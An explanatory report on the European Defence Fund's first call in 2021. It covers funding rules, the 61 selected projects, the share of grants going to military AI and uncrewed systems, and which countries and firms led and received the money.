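# The European Defence Fund's 2021 call: results and first selected projects

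## How the 2021 call worked and what was selected

The European Defence Fund (the Fund) is the European Union's programme for joint military research and development from 2021 to 2027. It gives grants to groups of companies, research institutes and other organisations from different countries to study, design or test defence technology together. It does not fund the production or purchase of weapons. The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs the Fund and holds a round of competitive calls each year. The first round opened in the summer of 2021, and on 20 July 2022 the Commission announced that it had selected 61 projects to receive a total of almost €1.2 billion in EU funding.

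The Fund addresses the division of Europe's defence market into 27 national markets, in each of which the government is typically the only buyer. In its *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025), the Commission described an industry fragmented by years of underinvestment, with its main contractors in a few countries. *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (European Parliament and Council, 2021) gave the Fund the general aim of making that industry more competitive, efficient and innovative, chiefly by getting firms to work across borders.

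The European Commission first proposed a budget of €13 billion, but the Fund started with €7.953 billion, of which €2.651 billion was for research and €5.302 billion for development. A 2024 amendment raised the figure in the regulation to €9.453 billion by adding €1.5 billion for strategic technologies. In 2025 the Commission put the working budget at only €7.3 billion, because the Fund had given up more than it gained to other programmes, including a secure communications network, ammunition production and a proposed defence industry programme.

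Two smaller programmes had tested the idea before the Fund. The Preparatory Action on Defence Research (PADR) had €90 million for 2017–2019, and the European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP) had €500 million for 2019–2020, according to the European Commission's *Defence Industry* (2021), the news release that announced the Fund's first calls. The Fund's first-year budget was to be about twice their combined total.

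### Research actions, development actions and who pays

A research action is a grant for acquiring new knowledge, with an exclusive focus on defence. A development action is a grant for work on a particular defence product or technology, new or upgraded. The border is less sharp than the names suggest, because both can include feasibility studies and design. Only a development action, however, can include a prototype, or the testing, qualification and certification that come after it. (Qualification means showing that a design meets its specified requirements; certification is a national authority's confirmation that the product complies with the regulations.)

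Applicants form a consortium and appoint one member as coordinator, who deals with the Commission on behalf of the rest. A consortium needs at least three organisations from three EU states or associated countries, which in practice meant the EU and Norway. At least three members, from at least two countries, must be independent of one another, so that a single corporate group cannot fill the quota with its own subsidiaries. The European Parliament and Council exempted feasibility studies and disruptive technologies (those that could radically change defence) from the three-country rule. For the 2021 disruptive-technology calls, the Commission required two independent organisations from two countries. A company based in the EU but controlled by owners elsewhere can take part only if its host government approves security guarantees.

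Development consortia must meet additional conditions. Design work must be based on military requirements that at least two states have agreed. From the prototype stage onwards, the consortium must also provide documents from national authorities showing that at least two states intend to buy the product or use the technology in a coordinated way, and it must show who will cover the costs that the EU does not.

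How much the EU pays depends on the activity. Research actions can recover 100% of their eligible costs. For development actions the Commission set a baseline rate for each activity in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 30.6.2021* (2021), the document that contains the work programme for the year:

| Activity in a development action | Baseline rate | Maximum with bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 90% | 100% |
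| Design | 65% | 100% |
| Interoperability, resilience and similar work | 65% | 100% |
| Life-cycle efficiency | 65% | 100% |
| System prototype | 20% | 55% |
| Testing | 45% | 80% |
| Qualification and certification | 70% | 80% |

A project earns a bonus of 10 percentage points if it belongs to Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework in which EU states commit to joint defence projects. It earns another 10 if mid-sized companies, which are too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) but have no more than 3,000 staff, carry at least 15% of an activity's costs. If SMEs carry at least 10% of the costs, those from the same countries as the larger partners add their percentage share of the costs, up to 5 points, and those from other countries add twice their share. The total bonus cannot exceed 35 points.

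For example, a prototype that costs €10 million would have a baseline grant of €2 million. It would earn a bonus of 10 percentage points if the work belongs to a PESCO project, 10 if mid-sized companies carry 15% of the costs, and 20 if SMEs from countries with no larger partner carry 10%. These bonuses add up to 40 points but are capped at 35, so the grant would rise to €5.5 million. The SMEs would account for half of the uncapped bonus with only a tenth of the spending, which gives a large contractor a good reason to look for small partners abroad.

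### From the work programme to the grant agreements

The Commission adopted the first work programme on 30 June 2021, after 20 preparatory meetings with the states' representatives. It contained 23 calls covering 37 topics, with 11 calls for research actions and 12 for development actions. Some topics left little room for competing projects. For example, the naval development call offered up to €60 million to design one type of patrol corvette and would fund at most one proposal. Three open calls, two of them for consortia of small firms, let applicants choose their subject and capped each grant at €4 million.

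The European Commission had about €1.22 billion to spend in the 2021 call, with €930 million from that year's budget and a €290 million top-up from the 2022 budget. It said the top-up would let it start large development projects at once and still cover a broad range of other topics. The whole top-up went to three fields of development: €109 million each to air combat and ground combat, and €72 million to air and missile defence.

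Applicants had until 17:00 on 9 December 2021 to submit their proposals, in a single stage with no preliminary outline. The European Commission received 142. In its first count, *European Defence Industry submits over 140 joint defence R&D proposals* (2021), the Commission noted that the SME calls had drawn the strongest response and that one proposal in five dealt with disruptive technologies.

The evaluation took the first half of 2022. The Commission had the help of 113 independent experts, and the law gave them six things to judge:

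- excellence or potential for disruption
- innovation
- the competitiveness of European industry
- Europe's independence from outside suppliers
- new cooperation across borders, especially with smaller firms
- the quality of the plan for carrying out the work

Development proposals were also judged on the product's lifetime costs and on states' commitments to use or maintain it jointly. An ethics review was required before any agreement could be signed.

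When the Commission published its announcement on 20 July 2022 (reprinted in Valpolini, 2022, *Defence Industry*), no consortium had a contract. The Commission still had to prepare a grant agreement with each one, which would turn the selected proposal into a funded project, and the terms could change during this preparation. It adopted the formal award decision on 2 December 2022 and planned to sign the agreements before the end of the year.

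Twelve days after the award decision, the European Commission (2022) handed the management of four projects, worth €190 million, to the European Defence Agency and OCCAR, an organisation that manages joint armament programmes. The Agency took on a radar project and one on ballistic protection. OCCAR took on the patrol corvette and a concept for an interceptor against hypersonic threats. The first projects of the round began work in early 2023, more than a year after the deadline for proposals.

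### What the Commission selected

The totals by type of action, with the averages and the sums the Commission had planned for grants in June 2021, top-up included, look like this:

| Type of action | Projects | EU grants | Average grant | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 31 | €322 million | €10.4 million | €309.5 million |
| Development | 30 | €845 million | €28.2 million | €909 million |
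| Both | 61 | €1,167 million | €19.1 million | €1,218.5 million |

The averages are a poor guide to a typical project because the round combined small grants with much larger ones, with research and development actions in both groups. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Defence Industry*, which carries the text of the award announcement, 24 of the 61 projects came from open and SME calls. Those 24 received at most €4 million each, or €96 million in total, so the other 37 must have averaged at least about €29 million.

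For the fields of combat, Gessant, in *EU announces €1.2 billion for 61 projects under European Defence Fund*, gave exact totals in July 2022. They are most informative next to the budgets in the European Commission's *European Defence Fund (EDF) Calls 2021* (2021), a factsheet from the day the Commission adopted the work programme:

| Field | Planned, June 2021 | Selected, July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
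| Air combat | €190 million | €189.8 million |
| Ground combat | €160 million | €154.7 million |
| Naval combat | €103.5 million | €103.5 million |
| Air and missile defence | €100 million | €100 million |

The two columns hardly differ because the Commission and the member states divided the money among these fields in June 2021, before anyone had submitted a proposal. The competition settled only which consortium would get each share, so the field totals don't show where European industry had its best ideas. Smaller fields departed somewhat more from the plan. Cyber defence, for example, received about €38 million against a planned €33.5 million.

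The round's total funding was about €50 million less than planned. The four combat fields account for only about €5 million of that, and research received more than planned, so most of the shortfall must be in development funding for other fields. Energy may account for some of it. The Commission had set aside €133 million for energy, more than for naval combat, but gave no energy total in either the July or the December announcement.

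The Commission selected 61 of 142 proposals, a success rate of 43%. This was close to the rate in the last round of EDIDP (26 of 63, or 41%) and high compared with later rounds of the Fund. In 2022 the Commission selected 41 of 134 proposals (31%). For 2024, the Robert Schuman Foundation, a research centre on European policy, counted 62 winners among 297 proposals (21%). For 2025, Defence Industry Europe's *European Commission allocates €1.07 billion to 57 defence projects* gives a total of 410 proposals, which makes the rate 14%.

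Even in 2021, the overall success rate was a poor guide to an individual applicant's odds. Outside the open calls, there were 34 topics and 37 winners, roughly one per topic, so a consortium's chances depended heavily on how many others bid for the same topic.

### 61 projects or 60

Sources differ on whether the call selected 60 or 61 projects. The Commission announced 61 in July 2022 and still listed 61 in its award decision that December. Its current results page, *European Defence Fund 2021 Calls for Proposals* (2022), gives 60, as does the Robert Schuman Foundation. Press reports from 2022 use the earlier figure of 61.

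The missing project very probably came from the open SME calls. The results page has 23 project sheets for those calls, compared with 24 projects in the December announcement, while the sheets in all the other categories still add up to 37. If it was an SME project, it was worth at most €4 million, or about 0.3% of all the funding, which would explain why the total is still described as "almost €1.2 billion" after the correction. The project evidently dropped out after the award decision, perhaps because its members never signed a grant agreement, though this is a guess. The Commission names neither the project nor the reason on the page, and neither appears to be public.

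The funding totals did not fall with the project count. Subtracting the 2022 awards from the European Commission's (2023) combined figures for the first two rounds still leaves exactly €845 million for development and €322 million for research in 2021. The figures above therefore use 61 projects. With 60, the success rate would be 42%.

The main public record of each project is a one- or two-page project sheet, which the Commission warns is not binding. Of the 60 sheets on the page, 18 are dated January 2023, when the Commission revised some sheets to match the grant agreements. The other 42 date from July or September 2022, when the projects were still proposals awaiting a contract, so they may differ from the terms the consortia later signed. The sheets also list only the direct recipients of grants, while the Commission's participation statistics include affiliated companies and some subcontractors,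 so a count of names from the sheets will be lower than the official one.

Within those limits, the award documents are good evidence of what a consortium set out to do, with which partners and for how much EU money. They are weaker evidence of the rest of the financing. The European Commission put the full cost of the 2021 projects at €1.32 billion, of which EU grants cover €1.17 billion. States and companies have to find the remaining €150 million or so, and industry told the evaluators that some of the Fund's projects still did not have this money in place several years after the start.

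The Commission wrote the award documents before the work began, so they provide no evidence of its results. The Commission's test of success, in *The European Defence Fund* (2025), is whether member states buy what the Fund helps to develop. As of June 2025, no project from any of the Fund's rounds had finished.

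## The AI and uncrewed projects in the project records

The European Commission sorted the 2021 projects under headings such as cyber, ground combat and air combat, but had no heading for artificial intelligence or uncrewed systems (vehicles, aircraft or vessels with nobody on board). The relevant projects are therefore spread across six categories. Some study AI itself. Others are about ground vehicles, airships or drones, which may use very little AI. The two largest concern fighter pilots who will work alongside uncrewed aircraft.

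### Projects with AI as their subject

The largest grant for AI itself went to FaRADAI (Frugal and Robust AI for Defence Advanced Intelligence), a research action coordinated by CERTH, a Greek research centre. According to the European Commission's official project sheet, *FaRADAI* (2022), 35 organisations from 13 countries share €18.5 million over 42 months. They include Thales, Leonardo, Indra and the electronics arm of Rheinmetall. The project researches frugal learning, which the Commission defines as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings and learn from its users at a reasonable cost and without help from expert developers.

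Suppose a drone's camera software has learned from 50,000 labelled photographs to tell tanks from trucks. A new type of vehicle then appears, and the unit has only five pictures of it. The usual remedy is to collect thousands more and have specialists retrain the software on large computers. A frugal system would reuse what it has already learned, without retraining. It turns each photograph into a short list of numbers that capture the vehicle's main features. With two numbers, a typical tank might be at (2, 8) and a typical truck at (7, 3). The five new pictures average (6, 7), and the operator names that point. If the next photograph is at (6, 6), it is 1 unit from the new vehicle, 3.2 from the truck and 4.5 from the tank, so the system labels it as the new vehicle.

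Real systems use hundreds of numbers, and there are other ways to learn from few examples. If all five pictures in this example show the vehicle in a snowy field, the system may learn to recognise snow instead. If the numbers do not capture what sets the new vehicle apart from a truck, five pictures won't help. A system that learns quickly from little data can also learn the wrong thing quickly, so there is good reason to study frugality and robustness together.

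The Commission funded a second project on the same problem, KOIOS, with a grant of about €10 million. CT, a Spanish engineering company, coordinates the project. Atalayar's *CT leads the Artificial Intelligence project KOIOS supported by the European Defence* describes a shared platform on which AI specialists and military operators could exchange data and models, and AI that a unit could adapt to unfamiliar threats without a specialist present. FaRADAI won a larger grant in the same round, although CT's innovation director, David Prieto, called KOIOS the first AI research project in defence to receive EU money.

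Tena (2020), in *Knowledge Extraction, Machine Learning and other AI approaches for secure, robust, frugal*, a project page updated in 2023, lists four planned outputs:

- a simulation framework
- a set of military use cases
- measures of frugality, robustness and resilience
- experiments that other researchers can repeat

The measures may turn out to be the most useful of these. One system might reach 90% accuracy from 50 examples where another needs 5,000, but the first may use far more computing power or be easier to fool. Without agreed measures, a defence ministry could not compare the two. Mitiga Solutions' *KOIOS*, a page on the website of one of the partners, lists uses ranging from threat detection and the identification of rare events to autonomous systems.

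Two projects apply AI to cyber defence. Indra of Spain coordinates EU-GUARDIAN, which has €13.5 million for 36 months. According to the European Commission's *EU-GUARDIAN* (2022), the project aims to automate larger parts of incident management, which involves spotting an attack, judging how serious it is, containing it and restoring the network. The ten partners are to produce studies, designs and proofs of concept. AInception also aims to improve cyber defence operations with AI.

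Shephard's *European Commission allocates over €25.5 million to AI projects* gives a combined total of €25.57 million for AInception, KOIOS and two smaller projects, ALADAN and IntSen2. ALADAN is to develop an AI-based language tool, and IntSen2 is to analyse images from Europe's Sentinel observation satellites automatically. Both smaller projects come from the open calls for small firms, which capped grants at €4 million, so AInception must have received at least about €7.5 million.

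The Dutch company Embedded Acoustics coordinates LODESTAR, another of the small-firm projects, which has €3.7 million for 30 months. The European Commission's *LODESTAR* (2022) describes equipment for foot soldiers that combines AI with augmented reality, which overlays information on the wearer's view. The project builds on a common design for soldier equipment from GOSSRA, a project under the Fund's research precursor, PADR. Augmented reality is arguably LODESTAR's main subject, but the Commission also names AI in its one-line statement of the project's purpose.

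### Ground vehicles, airships and sea-skimming drones

COMMANDS (Convoy Operations with Manned-unManneD Systems) is the main project on uncrewed ground vehicles. The project is meant to let these vehicles travel and work with crewed military vehicles and with aircraft. Sener (2023), the Spanish company that coordinates it, put the cost at €26.8 million over three years, of which the EU pays €24.8 million. Seven defence ministries supplied common requirements for the 21 partners.

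Signalgenerix's *COMMANDS*, a page by one of the Cypriot partners, gives the reason for the project as the difficulty of driving on rough, unstructured ground where satellite navigation is weak or jammed, which is harder than driving in a convoy on a paved road with a good signal. There, a vehicle has to work out where it is and what lies ahead from its own sensors, and the consortium expects machine learning to help. Attackers could also get in through the remote links between vehicles. The Swedish security firm Clavister has about €530,000 of the budget to protect the vehicles against cyberattack, according to Shephard's *Clavister awarded European Defence Fund research project for UGV technologies*.

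The financing suggests that COMMANDS consists mostly of studies and design. The EU covers 92.5% of the cost. Since it never pays more than 55% for a prototype in a development action, prototypes can make up at most about a sixth of the budget.

EuroHAPS has more hardware in view. Thales Alenia Space, a joint venture of Thales and Leonardo, coordinates the project and signed a €43 million contract for it. Macey (2023), in *Thales Alenia Space Launches EuroHAPS Project for Demonstration of Stratospheric Platforms*, lists three craft for flight demonstrations:

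- a reduced-scale version of Stratobus, the coordinator's own airship
- a hybrid airship from CIRA, an Italian aerospace research centre
- an autonomous balloon system from the German partners ESG and TAO

According to Savage's *European Commission invests in high-altitude platforms*, the full-size Stratobus would be 140 metres long and carry 250 kilograms of equipment at an altitude of 18 to 20 kilometres. At that height a craft can watch a wide area or relay signals across it, and unlike a satellite in low orbit, it can stay over one region.

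In December 2023 Marc Botenga, a member of the European Parliament for The Left group, asked whether these craft would use AI to classify the targets that a laser scanner detected, locate radars and radios, or distinguish military from civilian objects. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for defence industry, replied for the European Commission on 5 April 2024 that the project planned no activities involving AI or machine learning. The word "autonomous" in the balloon system's name therefore does not imply AI, since an aircraft can hold its course with control software whose rules engineers write in advance. Breton's answer covers only this project, and an armed force could still run AI on the images afterwards.

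SEAWINGS is much smaller but clearly fits here. The La Palma Research Centre in Spain coordinates the project, which has a €3.9 million grant and was planned to last 42 months. Tena (2020) explains in *SEAWINGS* that the aim is a new class of surveillance drone that flies just above the sea. At that height, the air between wing and water increases lift and reduces drag, so the craft can carry more for the same power. It would also need no runway or launch vehicle. Flying so close to moving waves is the hard part for the autonomous system. The partners planned a series of increasingly difficult field trials.

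### Fighter pilots and uncrewed aircraft

In crewed-uncrewed teaming, piloted and uncrewed craft carry out a mission together under human supervision. Two projects prepare for this kind of teaming between aircraft. Each has about €75 million, more than all the projects about AI combined.

EICACS, the European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardisation, is to define standards for exchanging data between aircraft, both existing and future. A French fighter can direct a German drone or use a Swedish aircraft's radar data only if all three follow the same rules. Dassault Aviation, the French maker of the Rafale fighter, coordinates 37 partners from 11 countries. Its *European Defence Fund* announcement describes the work as a three-year study (Dassault Aviation, 2023). Shephard's *How FCAS and GCAP fighter jet programmes could converge at subsystem level* puts the full cost at about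 $88 million, or roughly €82 million.

Breton (2024), in *Answer for question E-003641/23*, wrote that EICACS was developing guidance on how to build, validate and qualify AI functions. The guidance would cover functions critical to the aircraft's safety, functions critical only to the mission, and less critical ones. Botenga had asked for at least five technical requirements for AI on board and the rules for certifying critical components. Breton named European guidelines and civilian standards that the project would draw on, but listed no requirements.

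EPIIC (Enhanced Pilot Interfaces & Interactions for fighter Cockpit) is to address pilot workload by developing a virtual assistant, along with displays and controls that adapt to the situation. A pilot who already flies a fighter and manages its sensors may also have to direct several drones. Thales AVS France coordinates the project, and the EU pays €75.0 million of its €77.8 million cost over 37 months. The European Commission's *EPIIC* (2022) lists studies as the only type of activity, so the grant does not pay for a finished cockpit.

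Botenga and Özlem Demirel, a member of the same group, asked which tasks would become automatic and which would stay under the pilot's direct control. The European Commission answered that pilots would "always supervise" all crewed and uncrewed platforms under their responsibility. It added that the grant agreement contained ethical conditions and that it was monitoring whether the AI complied with EU guidelines, but it did not specify which tasks would be automatic. "Supervise" could mean approving each action of a drone, or it could mean watching six drones and stepping in when something looks wrong, which would give the pilot much less control.

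### Armoured vehicles and a warship

The members of Parliament also asked about two large projects whose main product has a crew. One of them, the €94.8 million FAMOUS2 project coordinated by the Finnish company Patria, develops new armoured vehicles and upgrades existing ones. The European Commission answered that the project would not design, build or test new uncrewed armoured vehicles, but would "consider options" for using AI to manage vehicle data, deal with damage and assess threats.

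The Commission's answer is narrow enough to be literally correct even if the grant covers a kit for making ordinary armoured vehicles uncrewed. *FAMOUS projects*, by the Estonian technology company Cybernetica, describes a block of work under Diehl Defence on an autonomy kit that would fit different vehicles. The kit consists of driving algorithms, sensors and electronic controls for steering and braking. Installing it would make an existing vehicle uncrewed without anyone designing a new one. The description covers the FAMOUS programme as a whole, which began before the 2021 call, so the kit may not be part of this grant.

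The European Patrol Corvette, a €60 million project for a mid-sized warship, is at an earlier stage. According to the European Commission's *EPC* (2022), the work covers only conceptual studies and an initial design. The designers will, according to the written answer, assess how the ship could launch crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and will consider AI for the same kinds of task as in FAMOUS2. Their plan to consider AI is weak evidence that the finished ship will have it.

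These answers are still better evidence than the project sheets, most of which predate the contracts. By April 2024 the projects had their contracts, and the Commission was answering specific questions in public. But it was describing plans for projects that it had chosen itself.

### How much of the money went to military AI

The records allow a rough calculation, and the result depends almost entirely on what counts. Each line of the table adds a group of projects to those above it:

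| Projects included | Grants added | Running total | Share of €1,167 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as the subject: FaRADAI, KOIOS, EU-GUARDIAN, AInception, ALADAN, IntSen2, LODESTAR | €61.3 million | €61.3 million | 5.2% |
| Uncrewed platforms: COMMANDS, EuroHAPS, SEAWINGS | €71.7 million | €133.0 million | 11.4% |
| Crewed-uncrewed teaming: EICACS, EPIIC | €150.0 million | €283.0 million | 24.2% |
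| Crewed platforms that may use AI: FAMOUS2, patrol corvette | €154.8 million | €437.8 million | 37.5% |

The small projects hardly affect these figures. Without LODESTAR, the first line would be €57.5 million, or 4.9%. The table leaves out HYBRID, ALTISS and Mini-BOT, three grants from the small-firm calls that might also qualify. Including all three would add at most €12 million, about one percentage point, because each grant is capped at €4 million.

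Two large projects, EICACS and EPIIC, account for more than half of the €283 million, so the choice between "a tenth" and "a quarter" depends on whether a set of communication standards and a cockpit study count as AI projects. Each record gives a single grant for the whole project, so the public figures don't show how much of EPIIC's €75 million pays for AI and how much pays for displays and other equipment.

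Any single figure for "military AI" would therefore be misleading. A figure of 24% would include the €43 million for EuroHAPS, which plans no AI, while 5% would leave out the machine learning that COMMANDS needs for off-road driving. The lower figure is a fair estimate of the share that the Fund gave to projects mainly about AI, and about a quarter is a reasonable estimate of the share for uncrewed systems and the AI around them, though not of spending on AI itself.

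### What the projects have delivered

Most of the scheduled end dates had passed by December 2026. COMMANDS started in December 2022 and was due to last three years. *Frugal and Robust AI for Defence Advanced Intelligence* (Tena, 2020) gives 31 May 2026 as the end date for FaRADAI. SEAWINGS was due to end on the same day. LMT, the Latvian partner in FAMOUS2, announced that the project would run until November 2026. A scheduled end date does not prove that the work is complete, however. KOIOS was originally due to end in November 2025, but Mitiga Solutions gives 30 April 2026, an extension of five months.

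EICACS was also still active after its planned three years. Its partners met at Dassault's site in Saint-Cloud in March 2026 to present results on data exchange and the benefits of their proposed standards, according to EASN's *European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardization* (2026), a newsletter item from a European aeronautics research network. Further work was to follow. The value of the proposed standards depends on whether air forces and manufacturers adopt them.

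The same item reports that Thibault Lahire, a research engineer at Dassault, presented a paper on multi-agent path finding at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Multi-agent path finding is the problem of getting several craft to their destinations without collisions. A neural network can learn to do this well, but its decisions depend on many numerical weights that nobody can interpret. Lahire's method turns the trained network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

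In this technique, a researcher usually runs the network through many situations, records what it does in each, and fits a tree that makes the same choices as often as possible. One branch might check whether another drone is within 500 metres, then whether it is on the left, and then order a right turn. A tree ten checks deep can have 1,024 endings, but an inspector who wants to know why a drone turned has to follow only ten checks.

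The trees help with certification because engineers can check written rules before a flight, though rules that are easy to read can still be bad. A small tree may copy the network badly, while one large enough to copy it well may be too big for anyone to review as a whole. EASN says people can "audit, verify, and trust" the trees' logic but gives no figures for their size, their collision rate or how closely they match the network. The paper is directly relevant to the certification problem that EICACS set out to address, but the research as reported is some way from a system ready for an aircraft.

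LODESTAR has led to a second grant. Gressberg (2025), in *Teleplan Globe joins LODESTAR II*, reported that a project with the same name and aim began in Delft in October 2025, again with money from the Fund. The second grant shows the idea was selected in another competition, but not how well the first version of the equipment worked.

In cyber defence, the Fund has moved from designs to prototypes. The European Commission's project sheet *Artificial Intelligence Deployable Agent* describes AIDA, a project from the 2023 call with a grant of €26 million, almost twice that of EU-GUARDIAN. AIDA is to build and test AI agents that can act fully or partly on their own at every stage of a cyber incident. It has a different coordinator, CR14 of Estonia, and the Commission does not present it as a continuation of EU-GUARDIAN or AInception, though it takes up much the same task at a later stage of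 development.

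## Who led the projects and which countries took part

The 61 projects had members in almost every EU country. In July 2022 Gessant reported that 692 organisations would take part, with an average of 18 from eight countries in each project. France had 178, Italy 156 and Spain 147. The Commission calls these companies, universities, research centres and public bodies "entities". Each has its own legal identity, so two subsidiaries of the same group count as two.

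Participants came from Norway and every EU member state except Malta. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, gave the number of member states as 26 out of 27, while Gessant wrongly wrote that all of them took part. The European Commission's 2025 evaluation names Malta as the only member state with no participant in the first three calls. Malta's row is also empty in a table of participation in the 2021 and 2022 calls by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. Malta was still absent after the 2025 call, according to Fiott (2026), a policy brief by Daniel Fiott of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel.

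### Organisations and participations

The figures for France, Italy and Spain probably count participations, so that an organisation in five projects counts five times. They add up to 481. If these were all different organisations, they would make up 70% of the 692 in the round and leave only 211 for Germany, Norway and 22 other countries together. Spain's figure for 2021 is 147, but Atalayar put the number of Spanish companies and institutions in the round at just over 60, and Elcano lists only 97 for the first two calls together. Spain's Indra alone was in 19 projects. The official statistics also include affiliates and subcontractors, which may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

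At 18 participants per project, the round had about 1,100 participations. The three countries' share would then be about 44%, which is large but well below 70%.

In an earlier brief, Fiott (2025) counted 869 participants in the 2021 call, or about 14 per project. This average is probably low because the project sheets leave out affiliates and subcontractors. Consortia varied widely in size; 24 had fewer than ten members and five had 30 or more.

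A country can have more participations than projects. Belgium had 41 participations in 28 projects, according to the Royal Higher Institute for Defence's *European Defence Fund (EDF)*. French organisations took part in 46 of the 60 projects on the current list, and Spanish organisations in 42.

### Who coordinated the projects

In *European support to the defence industry*, written for the Robert Schuman Foundation, Brehon (2025) counted the coordinators of those 60 projects by country. France had 19 and Spain 14, together more than half. Greece and Italy had five each, Germany three and Poland one. The remaining 13 were spread across other countries.

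Coordinators matter because, as Fiott notes, they usually come up with the idea behind the bid as well as managing the project. These are seven of the largest grants in the round:

| Project | Subject | Coordinator | Country | EU grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU HYDEF | Interceptor against hypersonic missiles | Sener Aeroespacial | Spain | €100 million |
| FAMOUS2 | Armoured vehicles | Patria | Finland | €94.8 million |
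| EICACS | Standards for air combat | Dassault Aviation | France | about €75 million |
| EPIIC | Fighter cockpit | Thales AVS France | France | €75.0 million |
| European Patrol Corvette | Warship | Naviris | Italy | €60 million |
| COUNTERACT | Medical defence | not confirmed | not confirmed | €49.1 million |
| EuroHAPS | High-altitude craft | Thales Alenia Space | France | €43 million |

Together they come to about €497 million, or 43% of all grant money. A count of coordinators doesn't show this. EU HYDEF and the sea-skimming drone project SEAWINGS each add one to Spain's total, although EU HYDEF's grant is about 25 times the size of SEAWINGS's. Brehon found that 26 of the 60 projects were worth less than €5 million. Those 26 account for 43% of the coordinators but received at most about 11% of the money.

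Coordinators share the grant with the other participants in their project. Science|Business, a research policy news service, looked at how some of the grants were divided. Airbus coordinates ENGRT, a project on future military helicopters, but the largest share, €13.6 million, went to Leonardo of Italy. In EuroHAPS, two Thales units received €16.5 million of the €43 million grant.

A coordinator's nationality can be misleading because the Commission assigns each organisation to the country where it is established. Airbus Helicopters counts as French because its headquarters are in Marignane, though Brehon describes it as a wholly European company. In the first three calls, 24% of projects had at least one participant that was based, or had an owner based, outside the EU and Norway.

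### Where the money went

The Commission publishes the grant for each project, but its award decisions do not divide the money by country. The decision on the 2024 call (European Commission, 2025) lists each project's coordinator, the coordinator's country, the total cost and the maximum grant. For ENGRT II, the sequel to the helicopter project, it lists a grant of €100 million and only one country, France, although Fiott counted 45 participants. Adding up the decision's figures by country would therefore credit France with the money for all 45.

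Estimates by country therefore come from outsiders who have added up the grants to individual recipients. Science|Business did this for the first two calls and found that organisations in France, Germany and Italy had received 50% of the money, with Spain, Sweden and Greece next. The percentages are approximate because its data covered only €1.6 billion of the roughly €2 billion awarded. The data probably leave out projects that the Commission handed to other bodies to manage, since Science|Business named FAMOUS2 as one of the two biggest projects and did not mention EU HYDEF, which is bigger.

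The result was similar across the first three calls. Almost two-thirds of the money went to France, Italy, Germany and Spain, and no other country received more than 5%, according to *Who profits from EU subsidies for the arms industry?* (2026) by ENAAT, a network of groups that campaign against the arms trade.

Over five calls, Spain coordinated 48 projects and Germany 21, but their total participations were almost equal, at 467 and 474. Germany received more funding than Spain in the first two calls. German organisations mostly joined consortia led by others, which evidently put them at little disadvantage.

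A country's return on its contribution is harder to work out. The Elcano Royal Institute estimated that Spain had paid in about €200 million over the first two calls, and that Spanish organisations were taking part in projects worth €1.9 billion, including the shares of all their foreign partners. The institute warned that no single figure for Spain's return was possible.

Centre Delàs (2025), a peace research centre in Barcelona, provides the best figure for individual firms in 2021. It found that Leonardo, Thales, Airbus, Saab and Indra received more than 30% of the round's funding, which is at least €350 million, or an average of at least €70 million per group. The nearly 690 other organisations would have averaged no more than about €1.2 million each.

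Science|Business put the share of Thales, Leonardo and Airbus at 21% over the first two calls. ENAAT put it at almost a quarter over three calls, taking account of joint ventures, subsidiaries and major shareholdings, which may explain some of the difference. Thales Alenia Space, for example, belongs to both Thales and Leonardo, so there is no obviously right way to assign its grants.

The number of projects a firm joins is only loosely related to the funding it receives. Thales received €121 million from 70 projects in the first two calls, while Leonardo received €114 million from only 32. Baltic Workboats, an Estonian shipbuilder, received €18 million by coordinating a single naval project from the 2022 call, which put it among the 15 biggest recipients.

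SMEs made up 43% of the organisations in 2021 and received 18% of the funds. About 300 SMEs received about €210 million, an average of €0.7 million each, compared with €2.4 million for the other organisations. At most €96 million of the €210 million could have come from the open and small-firm calls, so more than half came from projects on topics set by the Commission, where small firms usually work alongside large ones.

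SMEs had a larger share under the Fund's development precursor, EDIDP. In its 2020 round, they made up 35% of the organisations and received 30% of the money, according to the European Commission. But that round was worth only about €158 million, so SMEs still received more than four times as much money from the Fund's first call, despite their smaller share.

### Whether the pattern lasted

By April 2026 the Fund had completed five calls. Fiott counts 282 projects and €5.2 billion in grants across them. The table combines Fiott's and Brehon's figures for coordinators. The 2024 figures for Spain, Greece and Italy are Fiott's four-year totals minus Brehon's totals for the first three years.

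| Coordinator's country | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 19 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 18 | 72 |
| Spain | 14 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 48 |
| Greece | 5 | 3 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 32 |
| Italy | 5 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 30 |
| Germany | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 21 |
| Share of the five | 77% | 73% | 72% | 56% | 81% | 72% |

The first call's pattern seemed to fade over the next three years. In *Unsettling shifts in the European Defence Fund* (September 2025), Brehon wrote that France, Spain and Greece coordinated 63% of the projects in 2021 but only 40% in 2024. Brehon also wrote that France's position was weakening and new leaders were emerging in the north, since Estonian and Finnish companies coordinated three of the five largest projects of 2024.

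The 2025 call reversed most of this. France went from 10 coordinators to 18, and the same three countries led about 60% of the projects. (Fiott's list for 2025 has 59 coordinators for 57 projects. The extra two probably led the medical projects that the Commission selected in a separate decision, so the shares here are based on 59.) The 2024 results now look more like an exception than the start of a trend, since a few bids can easily change one year's results.

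SME participation changed even less. According to the European Commission's *EDF 2022 Call Results* (2023), SMEs were 39% of the organisations in the 2022 call and received 20% of the money. In the Commission's *EDF 2025 Call Results*, the figures are 38% and 21%. The average project in 2025 had 18 participants from nine countries, almost the same as in 2021.

Participation from some smaller countries grew. Fiott counted 15 Cypriot organisations in the 2021 call, 24 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Estonia's count rose from 13 in 2021 to 19 in 2024, and the country has coordinated nine projects over the five calls. Slovakia, by contrast, had 13 participations in five years, compared with 588 for France.

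Fiott's total of 3,171 "unique entities" is the sum of five yearly figures, so it includes an organisation that took part every year five times. For the first three calls, the yearly figures add up to 1,912, but the Commission counted 1,366 different participants in its evaluation. The true total for all five calls must therefore be well below 3,171.

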